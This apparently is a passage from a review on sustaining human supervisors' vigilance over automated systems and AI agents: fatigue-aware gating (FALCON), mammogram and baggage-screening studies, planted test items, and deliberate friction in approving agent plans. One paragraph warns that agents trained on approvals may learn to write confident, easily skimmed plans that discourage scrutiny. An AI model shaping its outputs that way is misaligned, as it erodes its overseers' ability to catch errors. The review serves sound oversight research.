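fatigue: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − n_mid)))

The decline is steepest at n_mid, and k sets how steep it is. In the paper's first example, accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1 and falls towards 0.7. For a session of 100 cases, n_peak is 5, n_mid is 37.5 and k is 0.1. At the 38th case, accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ (1 + e^0.05), or about 0.85. At the 60th, it is 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ (1 + e^2.25), or about 0.73.

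Over those 60 cases the person averages 88%. If the model has an 80% chance of getting each case right, it is the better choice from the 45th case on, but a gate that uses the person's average for every case will still send the 60th to the person. The loss is small in this example. On cases 45 to 60, the person would get about 12.1 of the 16 right and the model would get 12.8.

The gate has to plan over the whole session, because comparing the two accuracies at each moment isn't enough either. Suppose the person is fresh and 98% accurate, and the model has a 95% chance of getting the next case right. Sending the case to the person seems to gain 0.03 right answers, but it also moves every later case the person handles one place down the curve. If the person would otherwise have handled 60 cases, they now handle 61, and the extra case adds only about 0.73 right answers to their total, less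 than the 0.95 expected from the model.

### How FALCON plans a session

FALCON trains its gate by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each right answer. The gate receives the image and the counter, and has a memory of the session so far. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the cases, for example 55% and 65%. Training then maximises:

right answers − λ_u × (excess over the upper limit) − λ_l × (shortfall below the lower limit)

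The two weights, λ_u and λ_l, adjust automatically. λ_u grows if the gate sends the person too many cases, until sending that many is no longer worthwhile, and λ_l grows if it sends too few. This works like ThriftyDAgger's budget, but with a minimum as well as a maximum.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images against four gates that assume the supervisor's accuracy is steady. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of cases that the model decides alone).

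| Images | FALCON | Best other gate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Cifar100) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photos labelled by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Collagen fibres (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON beat the other gates at every level of coverage. On the object images, without retraining for each pattern of fatigue, it led the next best gate by 2.5 points when the simulated person stayed accurate, 4.6 with normal fatigue and 4.2 with rapid fatigue.

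It is less clear that managing fatigue produced this lead. In the simulation, the person's accuracy depends only on the counter, not on the image. Once the gate has decided how many cases to send, the choice of cases therefore doesn't change how many the person is expected to get right. At equal coverage, FALCON can do better only if the model gets more of its own cases right or if the person's cases are spread more evenly across sessions. On the two sets with the fewest categories, its lead was largest at high coverage, where the person has few cases and hardly tires. That points to better selection of cases, although the larger lead under fatigue suggests the counter helps too. The number of cases sent matters most for fatigue, and the designer largely decides it in advance by setting the limits.

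All the people in these experiments were simulated, and they never recover during a session. Every case is equally tiring, and the time between cases makes no difference, so the gate can't learn to give anyone a rest. One test took its decline from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which real mammogram readers' detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but Zhang and colleagues applied that curve to a simulated person looking at colon tissue.

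### Evidence from a million mammograms

A much larger dataset from real clinics contradicts that curve. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The experts' cancer detection rate did not change as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most of them more than two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

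In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on, so the decline didn't come from harder cases being at the front. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small drop in detected cancers, about 5% over the first 100 cases, together with a 19% drop in false alarms. Both drops could come from readers growing more reluctant to call women back, rather than worse at seeing cancer.

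The English experts chose their own pace and breaks, so the data can't show what happens to someone who has to carry on when tired. But a gate that relied on the 1997 curve would have taken cases away from people who were doing at least as well as when they started. A fatigue curve needs checking against the actual job before a system acts on it.

### Breaks and rotation

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. They must then take a 10-minute break or rotate to another position at the checkpoint. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes two tests of this limit with professional screeners.

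In a laboratory study, 71 screeners inspected images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and some without. Detection did not decline in either group, and the breaks did not affect it, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

The second test lasted four months at a working airport. One group rotated after 20 minutes as usual, while the other could stop whenever they liked within an hour. The second group stopped after 35 minutes on average, and their detection of planted threats fell during a session only when they viewed many images per minute. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported no difference in detection between people who had to rotate and people who chose when to stop.

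Yet a half-hour break completely restored Mackworth's clock-watchers. The nature of the work may explain the difference. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* suggests the same explanation for other contradictory findings on breaks. A screener has to give an answer for every bag, whereas someone watching a clock can drift off without anything happening. Approving an agent's requests is more like screening bags, and human-gated supervision of a robot is more like watching the clock. Breaks probably matter more for the robot's supervisor, but neither experiment tested that.

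### Planted test cases

Airports also insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of about 1–4% of real bags, a practice called threat image projection. Screeners learn immediately whether they found the planted item, and the airport records how well each screener does.

Planting should also help people find real threats. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did, mainly because they became less willing to report a target. Buser's laboratory screeners likewise found a larger share of threats when half the images contained one than when an eighth did, but they also raised more false alarms. Raising the share of images with threats by a few percentage points presumably has a much weaker effect.

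Planted images can measure how well a screener detects prohibited items, but a reliable score takes many images. Buser analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who found more of them were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. But each screener had to see about 100 planted images before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, where reliability is the correlation between scores from two random halves of the data. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, which by the standard formula takes about 170 images. The number of images needed also grew as scores bunched together near the top, from 92 in the first half-year to 205 in the eighth. Replacing some of the images regularly should help.

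Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 agent actions a day, including two dangerous ones planted as a test. Collecting 100 test results would take 50 working days. That many results are enough to tell whether the person is a good reviewer, but they can't show whether the person is tired this afternoon. A single miss is weak evidence of tiredness, because good reviewers miss some too.

### Giving the task back for a while

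If boredom is the problem, giving the supervisor more work may help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people fly a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while watching for failures in the automation that monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only the participants who had been poor at detecting failures took it over, and a control group never did.

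All the groups detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Two of the groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures than before once the automation resumed. The improvement lasted through the following blocks of the experiment, but the study can't show whether it would last a working day.

Manual work also keeps people closer to the task. In a simulated air traffic control experiment in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. But manual periods add switching, and *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2013) warns that the drawbacks of handovers make regular cycling between manual and automatic control a poor long-term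 strategy. Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 also takes 11% of the supervisor's time, which the burden formula counts entirely as a loss. With a learning robot, though, the computer can record that work as demonstrations to help train the policy.

The opposite remedy, giving people less to do, has also worked. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which people controlled an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle together. When they got worse at detecting changes, the system automated part of their job, and their attention improved. These people had too much to do, whereas the engine monitors probably had too little. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping people's workload within a suitable range.

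### Highlighting what the supervisor has missed

A system can also leave the workload alone and direct the person's attention. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, are developing a display for someone who supervises four delivery drones, each with eight readings such as battery level and rotor status. A program estimates which readings the person has looked at and therefore what they believe about each drone. It then learns when to highlight a reading, using this reward:

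reward = −(weighted difference between beliefs and actual readings) − H × (number of highlights)

The weight is 100 for a rotor and 1 for the distance to the target, and H, the penalty for each step of highlighting, is 500. If a rotor fails and the person doesn't know, the system incurs a penalty of 100 at every step. Highlighting the failure for one step is therefore worthwhile only if the person would otherwise have remained unaware of it for more than five steps. Unlike an ordinary alarm, the highlight can stay off when the person has already seen the problem.

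So far this is only a proposal with a demonstration, which used a model that predicts where people look in place of a real person. The system often highlighted the right reading but sometimes highlighted nothing when it should have. Klößner and colleagues plan to test it with real users. The penalty is the same for the first highlight of a shift and the hundredth, so the system doesn't yet adjust to fatigue.

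### Does overseeing agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Rest can restore a supervisor's attention, but not a skill they have stopped practising. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's plan, a person needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People develop these abilities by doing the work, which the agent now does. As these abilities weaken, people approve more plans and examine them less. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage examination further.

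Their remedy is deliberate friction, meaning steps that make the person think before approving:

- The person records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The person chooses whether and when to see the agent's answer at all.
- At important moments, the system asks a question such as what evidence would change the person's mind.
- The agent can't take a consequential step without explicit verification, and may have to offer alternatives instead of a single plan.

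The paper also recommends enforced breaks, rotation, planted errors and regular practice without AI. Most of these ideas come from other fields, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee agents.

The evidence for skill loss is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) that suggests a risk of deskilling among endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies. The study can't rule out other changes in the clinics as the cause. Endoscopists who use AI still perform the procedure themselves, whereas someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice, so the effect could be larger. Nobody seems to have followed such people for long enough to measure it. People may adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, though Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an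 agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it runs. Experienced Claude Code users do change how they supervise, approving less and interrupting more, which could be either adaptation or decline. To help distinguish the two, researchers could plant errors over many months and see whether people who still do some of the work catch more of them than people who only oversee.

A more practical objection is that friction uses up the attention it is meant to protect. If writing down one's own view takes 30 seconds, doing so for 100 commands a day takes 50 minutes. People also avoid friction when they can. Many Claude Code users switched off permission checks, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves cite early evidence, from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. The same experiment showed that making people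 think first can reduce overreliance on AI, so friction can work on those who put up with it.

The objection is strongest against friction at every step, which Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for. They also want agents to group related actions for a single review, and automatic checks to handle whatever requires no judgement. Reviewing five plans a day would take two and a half minutes of writing instead of 50. Plans are a sensible place for friction, since Claude Code's users already reject them far more often than individual requests. No one has tested whether the extra thought would catch more of the dangerous plans.

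Passi and Singh (2026) observed how agents were used in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that the burden of oversight shouldn't fall on the user alone. A user can intervene in time only if they know what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it, and all of that depends on the companies that build and deploy it.

### Measuring fatigue and acting on it

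FALCON counts cases because it doesn't measure the person. A camera or brain sensors could, but the autopilot and air traffic control studies suggest that neither is reliable yet. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, however, describes studies in which air traffic controllers performed better when their brain signals switched on extra assistance. This is encouraging, but it requires controllers to wear sensors at work.

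Behaviour is easier to record. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less. They also propose two new checks, on whether the reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise and whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires.

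Such signals can mislead. The experts in the mammogram data became 25% faster and called back fewer women, changes that a fatigue detector of this kind would flag, yet they found as many cancers as before. Fewer disagreements, like fewer interventions, can also mean that the machine has improved. To distinguish fatigue from these cases, somebody has to check whether the decisions were right, either by planting errors or by auditing a sample later.

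Any of these measurements is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer could use records of someone's eye movements or review times to judge their performance. People who expect that have a reason to game the measurements, for instance by leaving a request open for a few seconds before approving it unread. Using the measurements only to offer the person a break, and then deleting them, would remove much of that incentive.

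Offering a break also suits both exhausted and bored people, whereas taking work away suits only the exhausted and giving a task back suits only the bored. FALCON always takes work away, because its model of the person doesn't include boredom. Buser's field study used no sensor and let screeners decide when to stop, which seems to have worked for them. This may work less well late at night, since the sleep-deprived sonar searchers became worse at judging their own answers.

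FALCON can pass a case from a tired person to a model that is reasonably likely to get it right. In system-gated supervision, handing the case back does not solve the problem, because control would return to the same policy that has just signalled it may fail. The robot needs a second supervisor to call, or a safe way to stop and wait.
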